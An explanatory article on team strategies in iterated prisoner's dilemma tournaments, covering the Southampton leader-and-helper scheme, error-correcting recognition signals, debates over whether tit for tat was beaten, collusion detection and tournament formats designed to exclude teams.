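DBS models its opponent with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, that give the probability that the opponent will cooperate next. It starts with the rules for tit for tat. If the opponent's recent moves have all fitted a definite pattern, DBS treats the corresponding rule as certain. When a move then contradicts that rule, DBS treats the move as noise and keeps the rule. If the contradiction recurs several times in the next few rounds, DBS treats it as a change in the opponent's behaviour and replaces the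 rule with a probability. It chooses its own moves by searching ahead for those that would score best against the model.

If a tit-for-tat program defects by accident after cooperating, DBS ignores the defection and cooperates again, which prevents the usual run of alternating defections. This works because most programs follow fixed patterns, which makes accidents easy to spot. DBS is weak against programs that always cooperate because it doesn't exploit them, and GRIM scored much better against them.

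Au tested how much the leaders depended on their helpers by deleting the same number of helpers from each of the three teams and recalculating the scores. DBSz overtook IMM01 after three deletions per team and BWIN after nine. Au had an interest in the result, but the procedure is sound because the programs carry nothing over between matches. Southampton therefore needed more than ten helpers to beat the best individual program under noise.

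Au also checked whether his own 20 entries had worked as a team. Deleting helpers raised the scores of most other programs, but deleting all but two of Au's entries lowered them, because his programs had been cooperating with outsiders. Versions of DBS scored about 580 points per match against one another, compared with about 530 against other cooperative programs. Copies of DBS could coordinate without a signal because neither side retaliated for mistakes.

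### Whether tit for tat had been beaten

Grossman reported in 2004 that Southampton had beaten tit for tat, and Jennings said the same of his team's solution in the University of Southampton statement. Kendall told Grossman that the rules permitted the team's approach, but that multiple entries made it hard to know whether it would beat tit for tat in Axelrod's original format.

Tit for tat finished behind individual programs as well as teams. It did not reach the top ten of the 2004 standard league, where GRIM and Omega tit for tat were the best individual programs, and it finished well behind DBS in the noisy 2005 league. But the Southampton leader that won the noisy leagues in both years played tit for tat against programs outside its team, so its victories can't show that it had a better way than tit for tat to play unknown opponents.

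The October 2004 blog post *Tit for Tat* objected that a leader's score is not its team's score. Drawing on press accounts, it argued that the average Southampton program had done worse than tit for tat, because the leaders gained less than their helpers gave up. A team that wanted the highest total could enter tit-for-tat programs, which cooperate with each other without a signal. The economist John Quiggin made a similar point in a comment on Bertram (2004), in *Iterated PD*, writing that Southampton had won only because the tournament rewarded the top places. Figures from Au and Nau and Au for the 2005 noisy league support both arguments.

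| Entry | Best program | Average of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Southampton, leader and 19 helpers | 433.8 | 379.9 |
| Li, leader and 19 helpers | 414.1 | 351.7 |
| DBS, nine versions | 408.0 | 402.1 |

Both teams' averages were lower than the score of the worst version of DBS, 390.8.

Southampton's defenders replied that the team had played to win under rules that rewarded the highest single score. Readers commenting on *Tit for Tat* pointed out that elections and wars also give most of the reward to whoever comes first. One asked why tit for tat's victories should count as a discovery and Southampton's as an artefact, when both depended on tournament rules. The question is fair, given how much tit for tat's record depends on the other entrants and the format, but it doesn't show that Southampton had found a better way for a single player to play the game.

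Others objected that the helpers weren't really playing a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are supposed to describe what each player wants, and a player who wanted points would not keep cooperating with a program that always defects. A commenter on Bertram's post asked what the slaves gained. The helpers gained nothing, but they served their programmers, who wanted one of their entries to finish first. For the programmers, a match between leader and helper involves no dilemma, because the best result is for the leader to defect and the helper to cooperate.

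The blog post *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* compared the method to Soviet chess players losing on purpose to their leading compatriot and fighting hardest against his foreign rivals. It argued that real players, unless they were genetic relatives, would make such sacrifices only in return for side payments or under coercion. A commenter on Bertram's post answered that soldiers and religious martyrs make them. Patri Friedman replied that soldiers use up resources before they die, while Southampton's extra entries used none, so the team had exploited a flaw in the tournament's design. His argument limits what we can infer about people from the result. It has less force for programs, which anyone can copy with almost no effort, as Slany and Kienreich did when they submitted 11,110 clones.

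The blog post *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) also called the multiple entries a loophole, and it doubted that helpers would survive if losing programs dropped out of the population. Slany and Kienreich answer the charge of cheating by noting that the organisers had said they would allow cooperating strategies. That is a good defence of the entrants, but it doesn't show that a contest with those rules can reveal the best strategy for one player, and Kendall himself had doubts about that.

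A later comment under *Tit for Tat* proposed a harder test, in which a team's members must score more on average than they would if they all played tit for tat. Without noise, a signal can't raise what members earn from one another, but with noise it could.

Rogers and colleagues ran simulations with 18 standard programs and 10 percent noise, in which a team of one leader and four helpers averaged 2.349 points a round. The best outsider averaged 2.218, and tit for tat averaged 2.245 in the same field without the team. Two tit-for-tat players earn about 2.25 a round from each other under noise, so five of them in the team's place would have averaged roughly a tenth of a point a round less than the team did. The helpers lost points to their leader but gained more from one another, because they didn't retaliate for mistakes.

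## Recognising a team-mate when moves go wrong

Helpers can overlook one another's mistakes only after they have recognised one another, and noise can also change the moves they use to signal. Rogers and colleagues saw that this is the problem of sending a message over an unreliable line, which information theory has studied since the 1940s. A signal should be short, because a leader can't start exploiting a helper until both have finished signalling. It should also differ from the openings that outsiders are likely to play, and members should still recognise it after noise has altered a move or two. These aims conflict, because a longer signal is harder for an outsider to play by chance but uses up more of the match and exposes more moves to noise.

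To find the best compromise, Rogers and colleagues simulated round-robin tournaments with 200 rounds per match, both without noise and with 10 percent noise. Each tournament had a leader, between one and four helpers, and 18 outsiders. The outsiders included tit for tat, grim trigger, programs that always cooperate or always defect, programs that repeat a fixed cycle of moves, and newer strategies such as Gradual, which punishes an opponent's first defection with one defection, its second with two, and so on.

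Each tournament was run 1,000 times, with new random signals for the team each time. The leader plays tit for tat against outsiders, so its score was divided by that of the ordinary tit-for-tat program to measure how much it gains from having a team.

### How long a signal should be

Suppose the leader's code word and the helpers' code word each have L moves, so there are 2^L possible sequences for each. If the team picks its code words at random, an outsider's opening matches one of them with probability 2/2^L, so the team recognises an outsider with probability 1 − 2/2^L. A one-move signal is useless, because the two code words are then C and D, and every outsider plays one or the other.

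Without error correction, two members recognise each other only if both play their whole L-move signal correctly, for a total of 2L moves. If each move goes wrong with probability g, the chance of mutual recognition is (1 − g)^(2L). The table gives both probabilities and their product at 10 percent noise.

| Signal length | Outsider told apart | Members recognise each other | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
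| 1 | 0 | 0.810 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| 5 | 0.937 | 0.349 | 0.327 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.229 | 0.225 |

In the simulations, the leader did best with a signal of about seven moves without noise and three moves with noise. The best lengths stayed the same when Rogers and colleagues changed the size of the team or varied the number of outsiders from 6 to 30.

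A rough calculation gives similar answers. Suppose the team's success is proportional to the product in the table, multiplied by the share of the match that remains after the signal, 1 − L/200. Without noise, members always recognise each other, and success is highest at eight moves, with seven and nine almost as good. A ninth move isn't worth adding because each move uses up half a percent of the match, and the ninth reduces the chance of a false match by only 0.4 percentage points. At 10 percent noise, success is highest at three moves, because every further move makes recognition 19 percent less likely.

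A three-move signal is still poor. A quarter of outsiders pass as members, and members fail to recognise each other in nearly half of their matches together. A seven-move signal would solve the problem of outsiders passing as members, but members would then fail to recognise each other in 77 percent of their matches together.

Noise might also make signals less likely to evolve. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, two programs that evolved without noise developed opening handshakes, while a third that evolved with 1 percent noise did not. This is weak evidence, since the three also evolved in populations of different sizes. Noise at that level would also rarely disrupt a handshake, since two programs using a three-move signal would still recognise each other 94 percent of the time.

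### Correcting a garbled signal

In an error-correcting code, only some of the possible sequences are code words, and any two code words differ in several places. If noise changes one move, the result is closer to the original than to any other code word, so the receiver can work out what the sender intended. The simplest method is to repeat each move three times and go by the majority, but this would lengthen a four-move signal to twelve moves.

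Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, showed how to protect four moves by adding only three. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where computers left running overnight would abandon a calculation when they detected a faulty relay. He wanted them to correct the fault and continue.

Hamming wrote his code in zeros and ones, which Rogers and colleagues read as defections and cooperations. The code has seven positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message and can take any values. Positions 1, 2 and 4 are checks, which the sender sets so that each of three overlapping groups contains an even number of cooperations: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

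Hamming's example, translated into moves, is the code word D C C C C D D. Suppose noise turns the fifth move into a defection, so the opponent sees D C C C D D D. The opponent then counts the cooperations in each group.

| Positions | Moves seen | Cooperations | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | D C D D | 1 | Fails |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | C C D D | 2 | Passes |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | C D D D | 1 | Fails |

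The groups that begin with positions 1 and 4 fail, and 1 + 4 = 5, so the fifth move is wrong. The method works because each position belongs to exactly those groups whose first positions add up to its own number. Position 7, for example, is in all three groups, and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. If all the checks pass, the opponent accepts the signal unchanged. The method fails if the same signal contains two errors, because the failed checks then identify a correct move as the wrong one.

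The code has 16 code words of seven moves each, and any two differ in at least three moves. Each code word covers eight sequences, which are the code word itself and the seven that differ from it in one move. Together they cover all 128 possible seven-move openings, so a member will interpret any outsider's opening as one of the code words. Two of the 16 belong to the team, so the chance of telling an outsider apart is 1 − 2/16, or 0.875. Without error correction, a seven-move signal would raise that chance to 0.984 but lower the chance that members recognise each other from 0.723 to 0.229.

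### Comparing the codes

A member reads a seven-move Hamming signal correctly if it contains at most one error. At 10 percent noise, the probability of a correct reading is 0.9^7 + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6 = 0.850. Each member must read the other's signal correctly, so the chance of mutual recognition is 0.850², or 0.723.

Rogers and colleagues also tried sending two Hamming blocks one after the other, and a stronger code called a [15,5] BCH code, after the initials of its inventors. The BCH code has 32 code words of 15 moves each. Any two differ in at least seven places, so a member can correct up to three errors. The chance of mutual recognition is

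[Σ C(15,k) g^k (1 − g)^(15−k)]², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where C(15,k) is the number of ways in which k errors can fall among 15 moves. This comes to 0.944², or 0.892. Rogers and colleagues print the binomial coefficients in this formula and in the one for the Hamming code upside down, with k above 15 or 7. Read literally, both formulas would give zero, but the probabilities they report for the one-block Hamming and BCH codes are correct. For two Hamming blocks they print 0.527, where the formula gives 0.523.

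The last column of the table shows the leader's score divided by tit for tat's when the leader has four helpers.

| Signal | Moves | Outsider told apart | Members recognise each other | Leader's score relative to tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 | 1.141 |
| One Hamming block | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 | 1.184 |
| Two Hamming blocks | 14 | 0.992 | 0.523 | 1.159 |
| BCH | 15 | 0.937 | 0.892 | 1.221 |

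With two Hamming blocks, members hardly ever mistake an outsider for a team-mate, but they recognise each other slightly less often than with three uncorrected moves, because both blocks have to be decoded correctly. The BCH signal takes up 7.5 percent of the match, twice the ideal share without noise, but still gives the best result. Using it, a leader with four helpers did nearly as well, relative to tit for tat, as the best leader in the tournaments without noise. The Southampton team used one Hamming block in 2004 and the BCH code in 2005.

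The figure of 0.937 applies if members match every possible opening to one of the 32 code words. But only about 56 percent of all 15-move sequences lie within three errors of a code word, and members could treat any other opening as an outsider's. They would then correctly identify about 96 percent of outsiders that opened at random.

### Choosing and protecting the code words

The simulations averaged over random code words, but a competing team must choose two. The choice affects how often members mistake an outsider for a member, but not how reliably they recognise each other. A code word consisting only of cooperations, for example, would admit every nice program. In their 2006 chapter, Rogers and colleagues recommend code words that are as unlike the expected openings of outsiders as possible, so that noise rarely turns one into the other.

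Those openings are hard to predict because many outsiders respond to the signal as it is being sent. Tit for tat, for instance, repeats the signal one move late. Rogers and colleagues therefore tried the possible code words against their 18 test programs and kept the two that led to the fewest mistakes.

They didn't have the computing time to account for the points scored during the signal, which they expected to matter less. Ideally, the leader would defect more often than the helper during the signal and the two would avoid defecting together, so that the leader gained from the helper before either recognised the other.

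A second code word doubles the chance of a false match, from 1 in 32 to 2 in 32 with the BCH code. It is still worth using because it lets helpers tell fellow helpers from the leader. The leader is supposed to defect, so without this distinction helpers could not check that other helpers keep cooperating.

Noise makes this check less precise, because a genuine helper defects by accident in a tenth of rounds. A mimic that always defects would still be easy to detect, since a helper will make three accidental defections in a row only once in a thousand times. More cautious cheating is harder to detect. If a mimic deliberately defected in one round in ten, its opponent would see about 33 defections over the 185 rounds that follow a BCH signal, instead of the 18 or 19 that noise alone would cause. If the helper never reacted, the mimic would gain only about 28 points from having learned the signal.

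### How the team did in the simulations

Rogers and colleagues report full results for teams using the BCH code at 10 percent noise. Scores are in points per round. Gradual was always the highest-scoring strategy outside the team.

| Team players | Leader | Average helper | Gradual | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.219 | 2.347 | 2.207 |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.246 | 2.298 | 2.168 |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.272 | 2.256 | 2.133 |
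| 5 | 2.568 | 2.294 | 2.218 | 2.103 |

When the 18 outsiders played without a team present, tit for tat came sixth. But a leader that used tit for tat against outsiders came first with just two helpers. As the team grew, its leader's score rose and every outsider's score fell.

With four or more team players, every helper also finished above every outsider, so the team filled all the top places. With three, the helpers finished behind Gradual, but the team's average score of 2.306 was still slightly higher than Gradual's.

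Rogers and colleagues also varied the noise and counted how often a team member won the tournament. The second column of the table gives the chance of mutual recognition with the BCH code, calculated from the formula above.

| Noise | Members recognise each other | 2 team players | 3 team players | 4 team players | 5 team players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0% | 36% | 83% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.989 | 43% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
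| 10% | 0.892 | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 15% | 0.677 | 44% | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| 20% | 0.420 | 36% | 69% | 87% | 93% |

A little noise helps the team considerably. At 5 percent noise, members still recognise each other almost every time, while outsiders that reciprocate have trouble maintaining cooperation. More noise begins to hurt small teams, but a team of five is hardly affected. It wins 93 percent of tournaments at 20 percent noise, even though its members recognise each other in fewer than half of their matches.

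The paper's text and table disagree on the win rate of two-player teams. The text gives 3.4 percent without noise and 70.2 percent at 20 percent noise, while the table gives 0 and 36 percent. Both figures in the text appear in the 2006 chapter by Rogers and colleagues, in the row for three team players. They seem to have kept the sentence from the chapter after rerunning the simulations. The newer table also fits the scores better. At 10 percent noise, the leader of a two-player team averaged only 0.003 points less than Gradual, which makes the table's win rate of 48 percent more plausible than the chapter's 22 percent.

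### Why noise favours teams

Two helpers that have recognised each other are programmed to cooperate in every round, whatever happens. At 10 percent noise, both cooperate in 81 percent of rounds and earn 3 points each. In 9 percent of rounds, a helper defects by accident while its partner cooperates, and it earns 5 points. In another 9 percent, its partner defects by accident and it earns nothing. In the remaining 1 percent, both defect and earn 1 point each. Each helper therefore averages 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89 points a round, only slightly less than the 3 it would earn without noise.

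A helper earns nothing against its leader when both carry out their moves correctly. It gets 3 points if only the leader makes a mistake, 1 if only the helper does, and 5 if both do. Its average is 0.09 × 3 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.41, while the leader averages 4.41.

Helpers always defect against outsiders, so they score roughly the same in those games as the program that always defects. The table combines these calculations with the scores Rogers and colleagues give for a field without a team.

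| Points per round | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Helper against helper | 3 | 2.89 |
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | 3 | 2.25 |
| Helper against leader | 0 | 0.41 |
| Constant defector against the 18 outsiders | 2.175 | 2.278 |
| Tit for tat against the 18 outsiders | 2.647 | 2.245 |

In a team of five, each helper plays four matches against helpers, including one against its own copy, one against the leader, and 18 against outsiders. At 10 percent noise, its average should be (4 × 2.89 + 0.41 + 18 × 2.278)/23 = 2.30, very close to the 2.29 in the simulations. That is slightly more than the roughly 2.25 each would have averaged if all five had played tit for tat.

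The same calculation shows how large the team has to be for this to happen. Compared with a team of tit-for-tat players, a helper loses 1.84 points a round in its match with the leader. It gains 0.64 in each match with a helper and 0.033 in each match with an outsider, or about 0.6 over all 18 outsiders. With two helpers in the team, the gains come to 1.87 and just cover the loss. This matches the simulations, in which helpers in a team of three averaged 2.246, almost exactly what tit for tat would have earned. Each additional helper makes the arrangement better for all of them.

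Without noise, the gain from other helpers disappears. A helper in a team of five would average about 2.22 points, compared with 2.72 for a member of a team of tit-for-tat players. Only about a quarter of the difference comes from the match with the leader. The rest comes from defecting against 18 outsiders, many of which would have cooperated. Noise removes most of this loss, since cooperation with those outsiders tends to break down anyway. The program that always defects ranked fifteenth of the 18 without noise and fifth with it.

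However, tit for tat is an easy standard to beat under noise. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that a player can remedy this weakness by sometimes cooperating unconditionally. Generous tit for tat, one of the 18 outsiders, cooperates in a third of the cases where tit for tat would defect. At 10 percent noise, two such programs average about 2.74 points a round with each other. A pair of helpers earns 0.64 points more than a pair of tit-for-tat players, but only 0.15 more than a pair of generous ones.

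Outsiders can exploit generosity, and generous tit for tat scored 2.198 in the noisy field, less than tit for tat's 2.245. Helpers avoid this problem by using the signal to identify which opponents to forgive, but a good enough reciprocator can work that out from its opponent's moves. In 2005, versions of Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy earned 580 points a match from one another, close to the 578 that two unconditional cooperators would each expect under the same noise.

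## Attempts to detect and exclude teams

The organisers' most direct attempt to keep teams out was the 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant. Fifty programs played, without noise. Jia-wei Li's APavlov won, and Omega tit for tat came second, 1.2 percent behind. Because the margin was small, Slany and Kienreich looked for signs that a hidden team had helped the winner.

### The APavlov case

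Slany and Kienreich started at the bottom of the ranking. Three entries had scored lower than both a program that plays at random and NEG, a program from the organisers that plays the opposite of its opponent's last move. Few authors would score that badly unless they had entered a helper, which scores low on purpose. Slany and Kienreich printed the opening moves of two of the three, TCO3 and ALT.

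| Match | Program | Opening moves |
|---|---|---|
| Against APavlov | TCO3 and ALT | C D D C C D D C C C C C C |
| | APavlov | C C D D C C D D D D D D D |
| Against Omega tit for tat | TCO3 and ALT | C D D C C D D C C D D C C |
| | Omega tit for tat | C C D D C C D D C C D D D |
| Against tit for tat | TCO3 | C D D C C D D C C D D C |
| | Tit for tat | C C D D C C D D C C D D |

APavlov eventually defects in every round while both suspects cooperate, just as helpers do for a leader after an exchange of signals. Omega tit for tat also received such help, though tit for tat did not, and its authors swore on their honour that they had arranged nothing with anyone. A reviewer thought the oath unnecessary, but they kept it because so much of their chapter was about disguised teams.

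Slany and Kienreich concluded that APavlov most likely had no team either. Both programs try to recover from mistakes, and Slany and Kienreich thought these attempts had accidentally triggered exploitable behaviour in the suspects. The moves in the table fit an even simpler explanation, because after the first move the suspects always play the opposite of the opponent's previous move, which is NEG's rule. A program with that rule cooperates with any opponent that keeps defecting, and tit for tat never defected more than twice in a row. The printed code of Omega tit for tat explains the timing, because its counter for erratic opponents reaches eight just before move 13 and the program then always defects.

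If the suspects kept to this rule for 200 rounds, each gave APavlov 978 points, Omega tit for tat 967 and tit for tat 450. Each suspect therefore gave APavlov only 11 points more than Omega tit for tat. APavlov won the league by at least 266 points (1.2 percent of the 22,182 scored by the program in 39th place), so the suspects' help can't explain its victory.

A program sees only its opponent's moves, so it can't help a team-mate without also helping any outsider that makes the same moves. Whether the help is collusion depends on why the programmers chose those moves, which a match record doesn't show. Slany and Kienreich conclude that nobody can accuse a program of collusion if the moves that trigger its help are reasonable for a program trying to win. Comparing matches can still provide evidence. Collusion is less likely if the program also helps the winner's closest rival, and more likely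 if the help follows an opening that no ordinary program would play.

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) presents a way to measure extortion from the record of play alone. In extortion, a player ensures that any gain for its opponent brings a larger gain for itself. The method calculates how often a program cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, and how far these frequencies are from those of an extortionate strategy. It detected extortionate programs in a tournament of 204 strategies. Organisers could similarly measure how much each program gives each opponent, but this alone would not establish collusion, which also implies an agreement between authors.

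### Is collusion undecidable?

Slany and Kienreich also argue that detecting collusion is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly in a finite time, even with access to the players' code. The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

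Simplified Collusion, a formal version of the problem, takes two whole numbers, i and j, and two deterministic programs that write sequences of Cs and Ds. The programs collude if both write at least i + j letters and, after the first i, one writes j Ds in a row while the other writes j Cs. The first i moves leave room for a signal, and the next j represent a leader exploiting its helper.

The proof shows that a program that could always detect Simplified Collusion could also solve the halting problem. For any program M, one can construct two new programs. The first runs M and, if M stops, writes i Cs followed by j Ds. The second writes i + j Cs. The two programs meet the definition of collusion if M stops, but not if M runs forever, because then the first program never writes anything. A perfect collusion detector would therefore reveal whether M stops, and Turing showed that no program can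 determine this for every M.

The proof is valid, but it relies on programs that may compute forever before they make a move. It also isn't specific to collusion. Someone could put M in front of tit for tat in the same way, and no general method could then tell whether the resulting program ever plays tit for tat.

The definition doesn't match teams very well either. It assumes that programs write their moves without seeing each other's, so they don't recognise one another. A constant defector and an unconditional cooperator count as colluding even if two strangers wrote them. Slany and Kienreich accept this, and point out that one defector and many cooperators could be a team, because cautious outsiders never defect first and so never discover that they could exploit the cooperators. But the definition leaves out teams of equals, and it covers Cosa Nostra only for values of j up to 25, because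 the Godfather regularly stops defecting to repeat its signal. Slany and Kienreich concede that formal methods alone can't settle what collusion is.

Simplified Collusion is decidable when matches have a fixed length. Two deterministic programs that always return a move can produce only one 200-round record, so the organisers can obtain it by playing the match once. A round robin of 223 programs, in which each program also plays a copy of itself, gives 24,976 records to check. If programs make random choices, the organisers have to repeat the matches and rely on estimates.

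Working out how a program would treat opponents it hasn't met is much harder. By round n, an opponent may have made any of 2^(n−1) sequences of moves. A full list of a deterministic program's responses over 200 rounds would have 2^200 − 1 entries, or about 1.6 × 10^60. Organisers could still find a short signal. To test for a helper that responds to a 15-move opening, they could try all 32,768 possible openings, defect after each, and see whether the program keeps cooperating. A 60-move signal would require more than 10^18 trials.

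*Endbericht der PG 474* (Baranski, Ehlers and colleagues, 2006), the final report of a student project at the University of Dortmund, describes signals that a search of opening moves would miss. A team could spread its signal over the match, for instance on moves 5, 13, 31 and 480, or its members could choose at random among many signals they all know.

Even if a team hides its signal well, its help still appears in the match records, and a helper can disguise that help only by giving less. If a helper always cooperates and its leader defects in one round in ten, the leader gains 40 points over 200 rounds compared with mutual cooperation. An undisguised helper of the Southampton kind puts its leader about 770 points further ahead of each outsider.

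### Three formats designed against helpers

The Dortmund group gave up on finding signals and looked for a tournament format in which helpers would be less useful. They had run a tournament at a campus festival in June 2005, with a limit of two programs per entrant, and ten entrants had used it to submit a leader and a helper. With standard programs added, the field came to 82. Baranski and colleagues replayed it in three formats, each a series of round robins:

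- In the ecological format, a program's share of the population in the next round robin is proportional to its score in the last one.
- In "remove worst overall", the program with the lowest total so far drops out after each round robin.
- In "remove worst", the program with the lowest score in the latest round robin drops out, whatever it scored before.

The English names of the two elimination formats come from Rogers and colleagues. The Dortmund group named both after Reise nach Jerusalem, the German name for musical chairs.

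All three formats rely on helpers scoring low. A helper earns nothing from its leader and little from outsiders, so it should drop out early and leave the leader to play the remaining round robins without it. Nine of the ten helpers finished between 71st and 81st in the ordinary round robin. Only the constant defector finished below them all, because it didn't collect the few points that helpers earned by cooperating during their signals.

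The table gives the ranks of the five best leaders.

| Leader | Round robin | Ecological | Remove worst overall | Remove worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netzer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meister | 2 | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| MN1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Zweiundvierzig | 20 | 41 | 33 | 43 |
| He-Man | 26 | 43 | 34 | 45 |

These ranks come from the group's full results. A shorter table in their paper has the headings of the two elimination formats swapped, but the full results fit their conclusion that "remove worst" hurt leaders most.

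Eight of the ten leaders fell in both the ecological and the "remove worst" formats. Netzer, which played a mixture of tit for tat and Gradual against outsiders, won every time. The formats work best against the most hostile helpers. MN1 rose because its helper, which finished 59th in the round robin, also cooperated with outsiders and so survived longer.

Baranski and colleagues also show that no format that only adds points can completely remove a leader's advantage. A leader scores more in the first round robin than a program that plays identically but has no helper, and it stays ahead because it never scores less afterwards. Whichever program wins, the same program with a helper would have beaten it. In one small ecological test, the helper had almost vanished after seven generations, but by then its leader had nearly three times the population share of an equivalent tit-for-tat program.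 The argument does not apply if organisers take points back, but the group thought this contrary to the usual idea of a tournament.

Each leader in these tests had only one helper, and the group expected the formats to be less effective against larger teams. A rough calculation for "remove worst overall" supports this expectation. Suppose a leader has 19 helpers, one of which drops out after each round robin, and each helper gives the leader a gain of 770 points on outsiders in every round robin it plays. The leader gains 19 × 770 points in the first round robin, 18 × 770 in the second, and so on, for a total of 190 × 770, or about 146,000, compared with 770 for a leader with one helper.

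### The Southampton reply

Rogers and colleagues tried the same formats at 10 percent noise, with their 18 outsiders and the BCH signal. They ran each tournament 500 times and counted how often a member of the team won.

| Format | 2 team players | 3 team players | 4 team players | 5 team players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Ecological | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
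| Remove worst overall | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove worst | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

"Remove worst overall" makes the team stronger. Under noise, helpers outscore most outsiders, so the outsiders drop out first and the team makes up a growing share of the field. "Remove worst" reduces the team's success, but largely through luck. One bad round robin can eliminate any program, including the leader, and scores vary more as the field shrinks. Even so, the next most successful program, generous tit for tat, won only 20 percent of these contests against the five-player team. When Rogers and colleagues repeated the round robins to average out the luck, the team did better in all three formats.

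In its ecological format, the Dortmund group calculated population shares as if the population were infinite, while the Southampton group kept the population at a fixed size and filled each place in the next generation with the higher scorer of two programs drawn at random. The 94 percent figure therefore doesn't come from a direct test of the Dortmund version.

None of this applies to games without noise. Suppose a leader, four helpers and ten tit-for-tat programs are left, and each also plays a copy of itself. Without noise, and ignoring the signal, a helper averages (4 × 3 + 0 + 10 × 1)/15 = 1.47 points a round and a tit-for-tat program averages (10 × 3 + 3 + 4 × 1)/15 = 2.47, so the helpers will be eliminated next. At 10 percent noise, which hurts tit-for-tat programs more, the averages are 1.87 and 1.97, and the helpers move ahead once only seven tit-for-tat programs remain.

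### Changing the entry rules or the scoring

A limit on entries restricts the size of the team one person can enter openly. In the noisy league of 2005, Southampton needed more than ten helpers to beat the best individual program, so it would probably have lost the title if the limit had been 11 programs instead of 20. Without noise the limit might have to be lower, since Netzer won at Dortmund with one helper, although it also played well against programs outside its team.

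Entrants can evade a limit on entries by submitting programs under other names. The organisers of the 2004 and 2005 tournaments apparently never noticed that Constantin Ionescu was invented, and Slany and Kienreich remark that Slany's 750 students a year could in theory have submitted programs for him. At Dortmund, five people sent in identical helper programs from different email addresses. The organisers compared the code and excluded them. Baranski and colleagues admit that this check would fail if someone coded the same behaviour differently.

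Slany and Kienreich predict that group strategies will dominate all future tournaments, because even programs that one careful person has selected may help one another by accident. The single-entry league doesn't support such a strong claim, because two apparently independent programs took the first two places and both gained almost the same amount from accidental help.

Scoring each team by its members' average would make sacrifice unprofitable, since a leader and helper together earn less than two cooperators. But members could still favour one another, and under noise they could win by doing so, as teams of three or more would have done in the simulations by Rogers and colleagues. Entrants would also have a new reason to hide their helpers, because a helper submitted under another name would still raise the leader's score without lowering the team's average.

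Making entries anonymous would be the least effective measure, because programs in these tournaments never learned who had written their opponents. If organisers didn't know the entrants' names either, they couldn't enforce a limit or calculate a team's average.

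## Whether teams survive when success decides who is copied

A team can win a tournament even if its helpers score poorly, because only the leader has to finish first. Low scores do matter if a program's score decides how many copies of it enter the next generation. Soon after the 2004 tournament, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in the blog post *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) that the Southampton team would not survive under those conditions. He imagined a mutant that uses the team's signal to recognise leaders, always defects against them, and plays tit for tat with everyone else. The mutant should outscore ordinary helpers and replace them, and leaders would lose their advantage without helpers.

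In a 200-round match without noise, an ordinary Southampton helper earns nothing from its leader after the seven-move signal. The mutant earns 1 point in each of the remaining 193 rounds. It can also cooperate with nice outsiders, whereas ordinary helpers defect against them. Most leaders lost ground in the Dortmund students' ecological format, which fits Shalizi's prediction.

The objection assumes that leaders and helpers are separate types, and that each type multiplies according to its own score. Shalizi considered the case where they are related, like the queens and sterile workers of social insects. Helpers could then survive through their relatives' offspring. But the payoffs would have to count those offspring, and he thought the game would no longer really be a prisoner's dilemma. A single program that sometimes leads and sometimes helps would also escape the objection, because some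 copies of a successful leader would later act as helpers.

Noise can protect a team against outsiders, but its helpers may still do better by abandoning their leader. In the Southampton simulations at 10 percent noise, helpers in a team of five outscored every outsider, so they wouldn't die out merely for being helpers. But a helper earns only 0.41 points a round from its leader, and would earn 1.29 by defecting against it. If it kept cooperating with the other helpers, it would lose nothing elsewhere. Helpers that all made this change would form a team of equals.

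### Leaders and helpers on a grid

Jiawei Li's APavlov won the single-entry league in 2005, and Graham Kendall ran the tournaments. The two had already designed a team of equals for evolutionary contests, the Collective Strategy of 2009. It cooperates on its first move, defects on its second, and then follows the rule of the careful signaller described earlier. A mimic can exploit that rule only once.

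In *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for conditions in which a team with leaders and helpers could also survive. They agree with Shalizi that in an ordinary evolving population the helpers soon die out, and the leaders then lose their advantage. They changed the setup so that one program plays both roles and each copy plays only its neighbours.

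Every copy starts as a leader. In each generation, a leader has a 0.7 chance of becoming a helper, and helpers never change back. All copies open with C, D, C, C, D and defect for good against any opponent that opens differently. On the sixth move a leader cooperates and a helper defects, which reveals their roles. When a leader meets a helper, the leader defects for the rest of the match while the helper cooperates. Two leaders cooperate, and two helpers alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

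The programs occupy the squares of a 200 by 200 grid, and each plays its eight neighbours. After every generation, each square goes to the program with the highest total score among its current owner and the eight neighbours. Li and colleagues work out what happens when the team borders tit for tat. Their formulas give the scores below for 50-round matches.

| Match | First program | Second program |
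|---|---|---|
| Leader against helper | 231 | 16 |
| Leader against leader | 146 | 146 |
| Helper against helper | 100 | 100 |
| Team member against tit for tat | 56 | 51 |
| Tit for tat against tit for tat | 150 | 150 |

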